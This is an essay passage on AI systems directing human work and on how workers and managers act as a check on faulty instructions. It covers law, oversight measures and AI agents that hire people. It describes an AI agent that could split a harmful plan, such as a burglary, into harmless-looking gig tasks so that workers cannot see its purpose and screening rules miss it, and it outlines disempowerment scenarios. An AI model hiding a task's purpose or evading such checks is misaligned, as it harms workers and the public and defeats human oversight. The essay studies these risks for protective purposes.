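At UC Davis, the union's contract allowed Beebe to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced the BioButton, a sensor that patients wear on their chests. She asked how quickly nurses had to respond to its alerts and got few clear answers. The hospital told nurses that the device could help detect a type of stroke early, but Beebe pointed out that it didn't measure early signs such as slurred speech. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked such questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because a trial showed that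 its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The nurses had made a similar complaint, but the hospital based its decision on the trial.

A recognised right to override software can also create new risks for workers. Castillo told the Senate that AI companies and hospitals regularly claim clinicians who are allowed to override software are liable for any harm to patients. A nurse could then face blame for following a wrong alert as well as for ignoring a correct one.

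### Routes with no exit

Delivery drivers usually have no doctor nearby and no contract that entitles them to a meeting. Diana Enriquez, a sociologist, studied the automation of work at Amazon and Uber for her doctorate at Princeton. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a route that an Amazon driver posted in an employee chat in 2019. The route had no way in or out, and the driver asked whether to leave it and get an automatic citation, or to drive in circles for five hours and never deliver the package. Over the next week, other drivers replied with nearly a hundred similar problems.

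The thread is good evidence that drivers notice impossible routes, but such routes are easy to notice because nobody can complete them. It also shows that a complaint can reach a large audience without reaching anyone who can fix the map. Drivers often have no human manager to appeal to, as Enriquez noted in her earlier article for Tech Policy Press.

That article describes a driver who knows that the road ahead is hazardous. Leaving the route may lead to a warning, and a driver who gets too many will lose the job. Staying on the route may cause damage that costs more to repair than the trip pays. If drivers lose their jobs after a third warning within a year and the app sends one bad route a month, even a driver with perfect judgement can safely refuse only two of the twelve, or 17%. A sensible driver would save those refusals for the worst routes and follow the app on the other ten.

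Enriquez writes that her research found "most workers lose their jobs for failing to obey" optimised instructions under such conditions. She gives no count in the article, and the sentence could mean either that most workers lose their jobs for disobeying or that most of those who lose their jobs lose them for that reason. If 10 of 100 drivers lost their jobs, six of them for leaving the route, only the second reading would be true. Her interviews and the chat thread are strong evidence that drivers face penalties for sensible detours, but they don't establish how often drivers lose their jobs as a result.

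### Managers who switched the software off

Amazon's warehouse managers have objected more successfully than its drivers have. Some managers kept overriding the company's staffing software, which includes a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes and selects workers to move from overstaffed stations to busier ones. Amazon's documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. The company says these figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

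Most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from internal documents and chat messages that Business Insider reported on in July 2026. According to IT之家, soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, which limits how far managers can depart from the software's plan, a manager asked the company to turn it off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily, before hearing the reason.

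Other managers did give reasons. They wrote that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in packages, or moved people away from urgent work. One manager complained that its changes kept packages circulating around the building instead of being processed the first time. Another doubted that the software could tell a tall, strong worker from a small 67-year-old when both were available for a physically demanding job.

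But some managers wanted to keep people in their own areas to protect productivity there, and Amazon's documents also mention managers who edited time records to hide excess hours. If moving two workers would reduce one area's output by 100 packages an hour and raise another's by 150, the warehouse would benefit, but the first area's manager would have a good reason to refuse. A manager may therefore override the software to protect their own figures rather than to correct it.

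Amazon's planners saw overrides mainly as a problem to remove. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a line from a planning document, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". One of the project's measures of success was fewer interventions by managers. Interventions would fall if the software improved, but also if managers gave up correcting its mistakes.

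Amazon disputes the report. It says that it is testing the tools at a small number of American sites, and that the quotations come from an early planning document and a chat channel that included only a few managers. Amazon also says that managers still make the final decisions, but this doesn't settle what it intends, because managers could be in charge during a pilot that the company expects to end in enforcement.

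Enforcing the software's plan would affect workers as well as managers. For example, a worker might be clearing a jammed conveyor when the software assigns her to another station. If she tells her manager that the jam will spread if she leaves, the manager can currently keep her there. If Amazon stops managers from departing from the plan, the manager will have to move her even when the manager knows she is right.

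Some managers elsewhere override AI in secret. Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from spring 2025 and found that some pretended to their superiors that AI had written a good draft when it had produced nothing coherent. They felt that a weak job market forced them to hold on to their jobs and complain less. An override cost $105 in the earlier example, and it would cost $205 if a weak market doubled the value of the job at risk.

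Such a manager has caught the AI's mistake, so the bad draft does no harm. But executives count the work as a success for the tool and may give the tool to people less able to catch its mistakes. Fifty interviews can't show how common this is, although the salespeople who pretended to follow their software's recommendations behaved in much the same way.

### Obedience to an AI supervisor

Experiments can separate the effect of having an AI boss from other differences between hospitals, warehouses and offices. In *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) report four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Lanz and colleagues attribute part of this difference to people seeing less of a mind in the AI. Participants' age and general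 tendency to comply also mattered.

That is mildly reassuring about orders that are plainly wrong. But many faulty instructions, such as the one to pack bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, may not look wrong to the worker receiving them. The experiments study how people respond to an unethical order, but a worker who hasn't noticed a fault has no reason to consider refusing.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which Scott-Sharoni found that humanlike AI agents influenced people less than robotic ones, which seems at first to contradict the finding about minds. In one experiment, participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Those who played with a humanlike agent cooperated less and less, while those who played with a robotic one stayed steady. In a simulation of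 a self-driving car, participants didn't consistently obey either type.

Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, since people tend to see machines as more objective than humans. If having a mind made every instruction more persuasive, the humanlike agents should have done better. The two sets of results could both hold if people want moral judgements to come from something with a mind but will accept factual advice from a machine. In that case, workers might refuse an AI's order to cheat a customer but still follow its directions onto a closed road. The two sets of experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

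In all of these studies, people could refuse without losing their livelihoods. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) explain in *Toward human-centered AI management* why imagined or low-stakes situations may mislead. People who only imagine working for an AI usually expect to hate it, but those who actually do so tend to report more favourable attitudes. People are bad at predicting how they will feel, and alarming news stories may influence those who have never had an AI boss. By contrast, in studies of real workplaces, workers who fear for their jobs may exaggerate their satisfaction in case their managers see the answers.

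Dong and colleagues assigned either an AI or a human manager to 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people already do small tasks for pay. They found no significant difference in performance, motivation, commitment or how fair the workers thought the process was. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. None of those measures shows whether the workers would refuse an instruction. Workers on the platform also lack the long-term ties to an employer that make losing most jobs so serious.

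The risk of losing a job could even reverse Lanz and colleagues' result, making workers less likely to refuse an unethical order from software than from a human boss. Suppose that people refuse such an order when the guilt of obeying would be worse for them than the consequences of refusing. In the laboratory, the consequence is mostly awkwardness, which is worse with a human. At work, they also risk losing their job, and that risk may be higher with software, which may record every refusal when a human boss might let one pass.

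| | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing in the laboratory | $40 | $20 |
| Share who refuse | 60% | 80% |
| Added cost when a job is at stake | $20 | $60 |
| Total cost of refusing at work | $60 | $80 |
| Share who refuse | 40% | 20% |

With other invented figures, the AI would still be easier to refuse, so the table shows only that the laboratory result may not carry over. Researchers could test whether it does on a platform like Mechanical Turk by planting a harmless but plainly improper instruction in paid work and telling some workers that refusing might affect their future assignments. They would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 40% versus 20%. They would also have to tell everyone the truth afterwards and make sure nobody lost work.

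Existing evidence suggests that laboratory results overstate how often drivers refuse. Uber drivers who accept passengers they believe to be dangerous would probably decline them if they were sure Uber wouldn't punish them for it. For nurses, laboratory results could overstate or understate refusals, because volunteers in an experiment feel less pressure both to obey and to refuse. Beebe obeyed because she feared discipline, but nurses also have a professional duty to adapt treatment to the patient, and Hart thought he was preventing serious harm.

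The experiments also leave out the manager who passes on an AI's instruction. Hart's order came from a charge nurse, a supervisor who was relying on the software's alert. People may be quicker to refuse a machine than a person, but that will help little if a person delivers the machine's orders. Most current systems assist human managers, so many workers probably get an AI's instructions from a person. If the manager isn't free to depart from the software's instructions either, the worker has to persuade someone who would be taking the same risk.

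## Can law, training and job design preserve the check?

If both the worker and the manager risk punishment for departing from the software's instructions, they will let many faulty instructions through, however good their judgement is. Employers can reduce that risk, and governments can require them to. But this only helps when somebody notices a fault, so workers also need to keep, or acquire, the ability to spot faults.

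Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 ways to keep people able to oversee AI agents. The list draws on research into how people work with computers, although a few items are new. The paper doesn't test the proposals, and it is about people who supervise AI rather than people who take instructions from it. The case for using them in AI-directed work therefore rests mostly on argument.

### Practice without the software

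One proposal is that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. The Italian postmen, for example, might plan their own routes one day in ten.

Suppose a postman delivers 100 parcels a day on routes he plans himself, and the software's instructions raise this by 20%, to 120 (these figures are invented). If he does a tenth of his work without the software, he averages 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118 parcels a day, 1.7% fewer than 120. In general, the share of output lost is s × (1 − u/a), where s is the share of work done unaided, u is the worker's unaided output and a is the output with the software.

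| Worker | Output with the software | Output without it | Loss from doing a tenth of the work unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced postman | 120 | 100 | 1.7% |
| New postman | 120 | 60 | 5% |
| Picker in chaotic storage | 120 | 0 | 10% |

Practice reduces a new postman's output more than an experienced one's, but the new postman probably needs it more too, since the evidence that newcomers fail to build skill is stronger than the evidence that experienced workers lose it. An employer could therefore have just the newcomers plan their own routes for their first five weeks, about a tenth of a working year. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, this would reduce total output by about 0.5%. The new postmen might still forget the streets later, so they would probably need some further practice.

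The picker can't practise at all without the database. For such jobs, Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion of rotating people between tasks looks more useful, though moving a picker to a packing station won't help much if a screen makes the decisions there too. A day a month at the returns desk might help, because the picker would open returned parcels and see which mistakes had got through.

Even 1.7% may be more than an employer is willing to pay. If a postman's work is worth $60,000 a year, the practice costs about $1,000. Suppose it prevents $600 of losses to the employer and $1,400 of losses to customers. The practice prevents more in losses than it costs, but an employer who chooses to pay for it loses $400.

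### Planted errors and better information

Employers can also test whether people are still checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI's output. A person who misses them might get a break, a different task or more training. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors may also keep people alert when real faults are too rare to do so.

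If one in every 1,000 items had a planted error, a picker who handles 1,600 items a day would encounter about 32 of these errors in a month of 20 working days. If the picker caught 19 of them, the catch rate would be 59%, give or take 17 percentage points. That is enough to tell whether the picker is checking at all, but not to rank individual pickers. For a team of 100 pickers, the margin would shrink to less than two points.

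Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge people's performance. The tests would also become less reliable once people had a reason to game them. Amazon's pickers already trade tricks online, so they would probably soon share tips on recognising planted errors. An employer that looked only at team results would avoid much of this and lose little information, because the individual results are so imprecise.

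Planted errors would also help employers interpret a fall in overrides. Amazon's staffing project, for example, counted fewer interventions by managers as a success. Suppose workers used to override 50 of every 1,000 instructions and now override 20. If they still catch 60% of planted errors, the software has probably improved, but if they now catch only 25%, they are probably checking less carefully.

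An easier way to keep people thinking is to have them record their own view before they see the AI's. A postman could mark the order in which he would visit the main streets before looking at the software's route. This would give him a few minutes' practice each morning and make the software's route less likely to anchor his judgement. It would not help pickers, who have no decision to record.

Access to the data behind an instruction could help both jobs, if the employer chose the data carefully. A postman who is told "Bridge closed" may simply accept it, but "Bridge closed, last confirmed on 3 June" gives him a reason to doubt it in September.

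### Making it safer to refuse

Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage people from looking closely. A warehouse could take the less drastic step of adding a pause button. A picker who doubted an instruction could stop for two minutes while a named colleague checked it, and the time wouldn't count against the picker's rate. At one pause per 1,000 items, a picker would lose about three minutes of an eight-hour shift, or 0.7%. If pickers paused ten times as often, the loss would be nearly 7%, and the employer would want to know whether colleagues were finding any errors.

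A shift manager with a target to hit has a reason to reject every pause, so the colleague should work outside that manager's area and have no target that a pause would hurt. Mitchell et al. advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output goes through.

The colleague could also keep a record of each override, the reason for it and, where possible, whether it proved right. Somebody can check later, for example, whether a road was closed or a bottle was too tall. The record would let engineers correct the map or the database, and would show which kinds of override to encourage. The car-parts retailer's buyers, for instance, did badly overall when they overrode the system but very well on new products.

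But workers may refuse fewer instructions if the record includes their names, even if managers promise not to use it against them. The employer could store the instruction, the reason for refusing and the result without the name. It then couldn't identify the few people who are unusually good at overriding the AI, unless a union or safety representative held the names.

The evidence for these measures is weaker than the arguments for them. The experiments at the car-parts retailer and at Zalando show that employers can distinguish good overrides from bad ones, but not that workers object more often when objecting is safe. An employer could test this by planting errors, giving half of its pickers an anonymous button to report them, and leaving the rest with the usual procedure. If the first group reported 60% of the errors and the second 20%, the pickers had been noticing errors without reporting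 them. If both groups reported 20%, the pickers probably hadn't been noticing the rest, and the money would be better spent on training.

### The AI Act and the appointed overseer

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives these powers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned". Article 26 requires an employer using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The employer only has to give notice to workers who are subject to the system before starting to use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

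Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 stops an employer from appointing the postmen as overseers, which would entitle them to training and the authority to override. But appointing one supervisor is cheaper. If a supervisor oversees 100 pickers who each handle 200 items an hour, the software issues more than five instructions a second. No one can check them all, so the supervisor would depend on pickers to report problems. Gaube and colleagues' example of an oversight arrangement includes time for review and channels between front-line and senior staff. But neither article protects a picker who uses such a channel.

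Some directed work may fall outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits", monitors and evaluates workers, or makes decisions about promotion and dismissal. A system that lights up a bin for whichever picker is free isn't obviously on that list, although it controls nearly everything the picker does. It would probably be covered if it also scored the picker's speed.

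In the European Commission's examples, whether an AI tool is high-risk depends heavily on what happens to workers who say no. The Commission's *Employment* classes a shift scheduler as high-risk if it gives workers lower priority after they decline offers. A tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers isn't high-risk, because couriers can ignore it without being penalized or losing access to later work. This is close to the distinction between directing and assisting. The Commission published draft guidelines with such examples in May 2026, according to *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

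The firm advises companies to remove signals such as acceptance rates from the systems that allocate work. Following this advice to reduce legal risk would also reduce the penalty workers face for refusing. But the Commission left the courier tool out of the high-risk category partly because nobody keeps a register of who followed the tool's suggestions. A record of overrides could therefore make a tool more likely to count as high-risk, especially if the record names the workers. That would be an odd result if the employer kept the record to improve the check.

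None of these duties applies to workplace software yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. A warehouse that introduced its software in August 2026 and loses half its staff each year would have about 40% of its original workers left by then. The rules start in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices.

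### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives more direct rights to people who work through apps such as Uber. It doesn't cover the Italian postmen or ordinary warehouse pickers.

Article 10 requires qualified staff to monitor and regularly evaluate the platform's automated systems, and Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) notes that these staff have special protection from adverse treatment. As in the AI Act, this protection is for the overseer. But a driver who has refused an instruction does benefit from the requirement that a person take the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account. Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation and a review. If a decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.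 Platforms must also provide a contact person with whom workers can discuss a decision.

These rights take effect after the platform has punished somebody, but they could still change what a driver does beforehand. In the earlier invented example, a worker who refused had a 1% chance of losing a job worth $10,000, so an override cost $105 ($5 plus 1% of $10,000). If the platform corrected every wrongful suspension within two weeks, the worker might lose only $1,000. The override would then cost $15, and a worker who expected obeying to do them $50 of harm would refuse. If the platform corrected only half of its wrongful suspensions, the average loss would be $5,500 and the override would cost $60, so the worker would still obey. With these figures, the platform would have to correct more than 61% of wrongful suspensions before the worker would refuse.

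Workers would also need to believe the review works. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas, where the directive doesn't apply. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey doesn't show how many of the rest had done something wrong. The Commission's examples include a ride-hailing platform where humans formally oversee pay but appeals rarely change anything.

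EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). It can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistleblower protection directive.

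| Provision | Appointed overseer | Directed worker | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can override or stop the system | No power unless appointed | Starts for workplace systems in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Gets training, authority and support | Gets notice | Starts for workplace systems in December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Protected from adverse treatment | A human decides on suspension | Four countries met the deadline |
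| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | – | Explanation, review, and correction or compensation | Four countries met the deadline |

Some regulators have acted without waiting for new national laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

### Refusing dangerous work

Older safety laws protect some refusals whether the instruction comes from a person or from software. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work protects employees who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also protects those who act to prevent serious and imminent danger to other people when they can't reach their supervisor, unless they are careless or negligent.

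American law has a similar but narrower rule. It protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. There must be no time to bring in inspectors, and the employees must, where possible, have first asked the employer to remove the danger. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor because a colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and they received written reprimands.

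These laws fit the driver whose app sends him down a hazardous road much better than the packer with the bleach. The packer isn't in immediate danger, and the bottles may not leak until the parcel is in a customer's kitchen. But such laws generally protect employees, and many platforms treat drivers as self-employed. The Platform Work Directive could also help here, because it presumes that people whose work a platform controls are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

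American rules on automated management have mostly dealt with pace and discipline. A California law in effect since 2022 requires warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and bars them from punishing anyone for missing a quota that leaves no time for breaks or conflicts with safety rules. The law gives pickers some protection if they slow down to work safely, but no right to reject an instruction because the item looks wrong. In 2025 California's legislature passed a broader bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

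American nurses who objected to AI got help from a nearby doctor, a union contract or a memo from management. A legal right to override the AI would protect nurses more reliably, but the law would also have to settle who is liable. If a nurse could be blamed for every override that turned out badly, while the hospital took responsibility whenever she followed the software, she would still be safer following it than using her own judgement.

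### Which remedies would satisfy whom

People who think workers see the faults but would lose too much by refusing would prioritize the pause button, the independent colleague and a quick review. The Platform Work Directive is the new EU law closest to what they want. The AI Act would satisfy them much less, because it gives an overseer appointed by the employer the power to override the AI. They would expect little from training alone.

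People who want checks outside the chain of instruction could accept the appointed overseer, but only with proof that the overseer finds faults, which planted errors could provide. This would partly answer Green's objection that oversight rules let institutions adopt faulty systems with a clear conscience. Employers who worry about needless refusals might also accept a pause, because a second person reviews the instruction before anyone departs from it. They would still want engineers to build limits into the software, such as one that prevents bleach from being packed in the same box as an ammonia-based cleaner.

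Some people believe that workers keep their skill by correcting faulty instructions. On this view, the best remedies give workers the chance to make corrections. The packer needs a way to correct the bottle's height, and the postman needs to know when somebody last checked the bridge. Planted errors would test this view fairly if some of them didn't hold up the work.

People who believe that direction destroys skill are the hardest to satisfy. Planning one day in ten would partly address Bainbridge's concern about lost practice, at least for postmen. But Braverman complained that managers had taken planning away from workers, and a postman who still follows orders on the other nine days hasn't got it back. Braverman's followers would see an overseer in an office as much like Taylor's planning department. They would want the postmen to plan every route themselves and treat the software as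 advice. In the invented example, that could reduce output by up to 17% instead of 1.7%, though by less if the postmen took most of the advice.

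## What is at stake if AI directs much of human work?

If one mail service treats its software's routes as orders rather than advice, that affects only its staff and customers. The stakes would be much higher if AI planned most physical work, because a harmful plan could go ahead unless the people carrying it out refused.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI might come to plan most physical work. They expect robots to eventually build more robots, which would make physical production grow extremely fast. But even with a good design, factories need years to make millions of robots, whereas a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one. They therefore expect a first stage of AI-directed human labour, in which AI tells people how to do physical work.

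A manual worker at this stage might wear a phone with a camera and microphone. The AI would follow the work and tell the worker what to do next. It would also use the data from all the workers to improve whole factories. On big projects, it would coordinate the work by tracking what everyone was doing and changing the plan as needed.

### A tenfold increase in output

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction of human work could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and AI could bring most people up to roughly that level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI could organise other firms as well as the best ones are organised. The number of manual workers could also double, as people whose thinking work is no longer useful move into physical jobs. Multiplying these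 gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about 10.

Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and the first two gains probably overlap, since some of the best firms are productive because they hire good workers. If good workers account for a factor of 1.5 in those firms' threefold lead, better organisation accounts for only a factor of 2, and the total gain falls from 12-fold to 8-fold. Measured gains so far, such as the 15% at the call centre, are also much smaller, though the assistant used there was far weaker than the AI that Davidson and Hadshar have in mind.

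Workers in this stage would still need strength, dexterity and the ability to follow instructions, but they wouldn't need to know how to plan the job. If the manual workforce doubled, half of it would be newcomers who had never done the work without AI. With the earlier invented rates of noticing (60% for trained workers and 20% for newcomers), the share of faulty instructions that workers stopped would fall from 15% to 10%. Some newcomers would bring useful knowledge from their old jobs. For example, a former chemist who packed boxes would know not to put bleach next to ammonia. But the next generation of packers might never have had another job to learn from.

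Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in footnotes that higher productivity might mean less freedom, and that directed workers might become easier to substitute for one another. They mention the second point because it could make wages more equal, but it would also make anyone who refused an instruction easier to replace.

### Why people who give orders need cooperation

The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have little power of their own. They need people to collect taxes, run the railways, keep records and arrest opponents, and they lose power if enough of these people stop obeying. In March 1920, for example, rebel soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up within a week.

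Sharp thought that people obey for several reasons, including habit, fear of punishment and a lack of self-confidence. Years of following a device's instructions could strengthen the habit and weaken people's confidence. His theory also works only if the ruler needs the people who refuse to obey. A government funded by oil exports, for example, can survive a long strike by teachers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry that AI could put whole societies in that position. They argue that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Economies and states also need human labour and thinking, so even the worst governments in history had to meet some basic needs or eventually collapse. If AI replaces that labour, strikes lose their force, and a state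 that taxes AI profits instead of wages has little reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, describes their political outcome as a state run by AI that works effectively but leaves people no democratic say.

AI-directed work falls in between, because the economy would still need human labour but much less human thinking. Workers could still strike for higher wages, which takes no special skill. Refusing to take part in a harmful plan is harder, because people first have to recognise it. Kapp's civil servants knew what he needed from them. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over thinking work first, so the clerks, planners and managers who can see most of a plan would lose their jobs before the people who load the trucks.

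### AI agents that hire people

A few AI agents already hire and manage people, though on a very small scale. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. One agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude and manages a gift shop in the city. SFist (2026) reports that Felix Johnson, who works there, answered an advertisement Luna had placed and interviewed with it over Zoom. He asked whether he would speak to a human at any point during the process, and Luna replied that he wouldn't.

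In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. One of the founders thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. The headline of *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) suggests instead that the AI dismissed the worker by itself.

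The company also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires the baristas and messages them, often outside working hours. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona has ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that the café doesn't use in any dish. The baristas have also stopped at least one faulty instruction. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and dropped the idea only when they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

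The baristas noticed the fault, objected and got their way, so all three steps of a human check worked. But they needed only ordinary kitchen knowledge, and they had little to fear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports Andon Labs' promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, although the promise ends with the words "For now". One barista told Brooks that the workers were fairly safe but middle managers should worry. He may be right in the long run, but Mona isn't much of a threat to them yet. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often costs at least as much as the day's takings.

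On the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, AI agents can post tasks and pay people to do them. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had come through connections meant for software. A person may have been behind some of these, but others look automated, such as a series that paid people to phone a public library and send the answers straight to a computer program.

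RentAHuman's data labelled 300 of the 303 job posters as human, including every one that had used a software connection, so workers couldn't tell whether an AI had hired them. A worker with an objection may not know whom to tell. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law with AI employers in mind. It isn't clear how much work the site provides, though. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

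### Twenty workers and one faulty instruction

Even if each worker is a weak check, a large group could be a strong one. Suppose n people receive the same faulty instruction, and each has a chance p of stopping it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them stops it is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 people independently has the 15% chance from the first section's three-step example, the chance that at least one of them stops the fault is 1 − 0.85^20, or 96%. If each person's chance is only 1%, the group's chance falls to 18%. A 95% chance of stopping the fault requires 19 people at 15% each, but 299 people at 1% each.

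These figures hold only if the workers' chances of stopping a fault are independent, but directed workers see the same data and may all have learned the job from the same app. A database error like the one with the red kettle would mislead all 20 pickers. Suppose that four out of five faults look fine to everybody who learned from the app, and that each worker has a 75% chance of stopping any other fault. The average worker still stops 15% of faults (a fifth of 75%), but 20 workers together stop only 20%, and hiring more workers with the same background wouldn't raise that.

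One person with a different background would help a great deal. Suppose one of the 20 learned the job before the app arrived and has a 50% chance of stopping the faults the others can't see. The group would then stop 60% of all faults (20% plus half of the other 80%). So a few people who learned the work another way may be worth more than many additional workers, as long as the others can hear from them.

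Splitting a job into small tasks can hide its purpose even from people with very different backgrounds. Suppose an AI agent is helping a burglar. It pays one person to photograph a row of houses, another to phone an owner about a delivery date and a third to hire a van. All three may be honest and observant, but they have no reason to refuse because they don't know what the tasks are for, and skill at photography or driving won't tell them. They might work it out if they compared notes, but they don't know that the others exist.

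Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its purpose. In one case, an account connected through software requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The item could be a birthday present or something harmful, and the courier would probably find it hard to tell which.

The website is better placed than the workers to check tasks, because it has access to all of them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after studying those same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also assess each task separately, so they would miss the burglar. A better filter could detect tasks that are suspicious in combination, but an agent could evade it by using several websites.

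### When one refusal is enough

The 96% also depends on one successful objection stopping the harm for everyone. That is realistic for some harms but not others, as these invented cases show.

| Case | What one refusal achieves | Who has to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends a contaminated medicine to 20 pharmacies, and a report from any of them leads to a recall | Stops all 20 deliveries | One pharmacist |
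| Software tells 20 packers to put bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, and nobody passes on their reports | Stops one box | Every packer |
| An agent needs one person for a harmful task and can keep asking others | Delays the task | Everybody it asks |
| A government needs at least 700 of its 1,000 officials to enforce an unjust order | Almost nothing | More than 300 officials |

In the third case, a large pool of workers helps whoever gives the orders. Suppose 95% of people would refuse the task. If the agent asks up to 20 people one after another, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. RentAHuman reported more than half a million registered workers within two weeks of opening, so an agent there could ask many more than 20.

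In the fourth case, people who decide independently are very unlikely to succeed. If each of the 1,000 officials had a 15% chance of refusing, about 150 would refuse, and the chance of more than 300 doing so would be practically zero. Mass refusals happen because people influence one another. Each person who refuses makes refusing a little safer for the next, since no government can easily dismiss a third of its staff.

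A group of workers therefore needs different backgrounds to catch a hidden fault, but it also needs close contact to organise a mass refusal. AI-directed work could weaken both, because workers may all learn from the same app and rarely meet. People who take separate jobs from an AI agent may never learn one another's names. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI could give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to coordinate.

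A loss of skill would weaken mass refusal less than the other kind of check. An official needs little training to recognise an order to evict the neighbours, and workers directed by AI could presumably recognise one too. They are much less likely to recognise a harmful plan made up of thousands of ordinary deliveries.

### If robots replace directed workers

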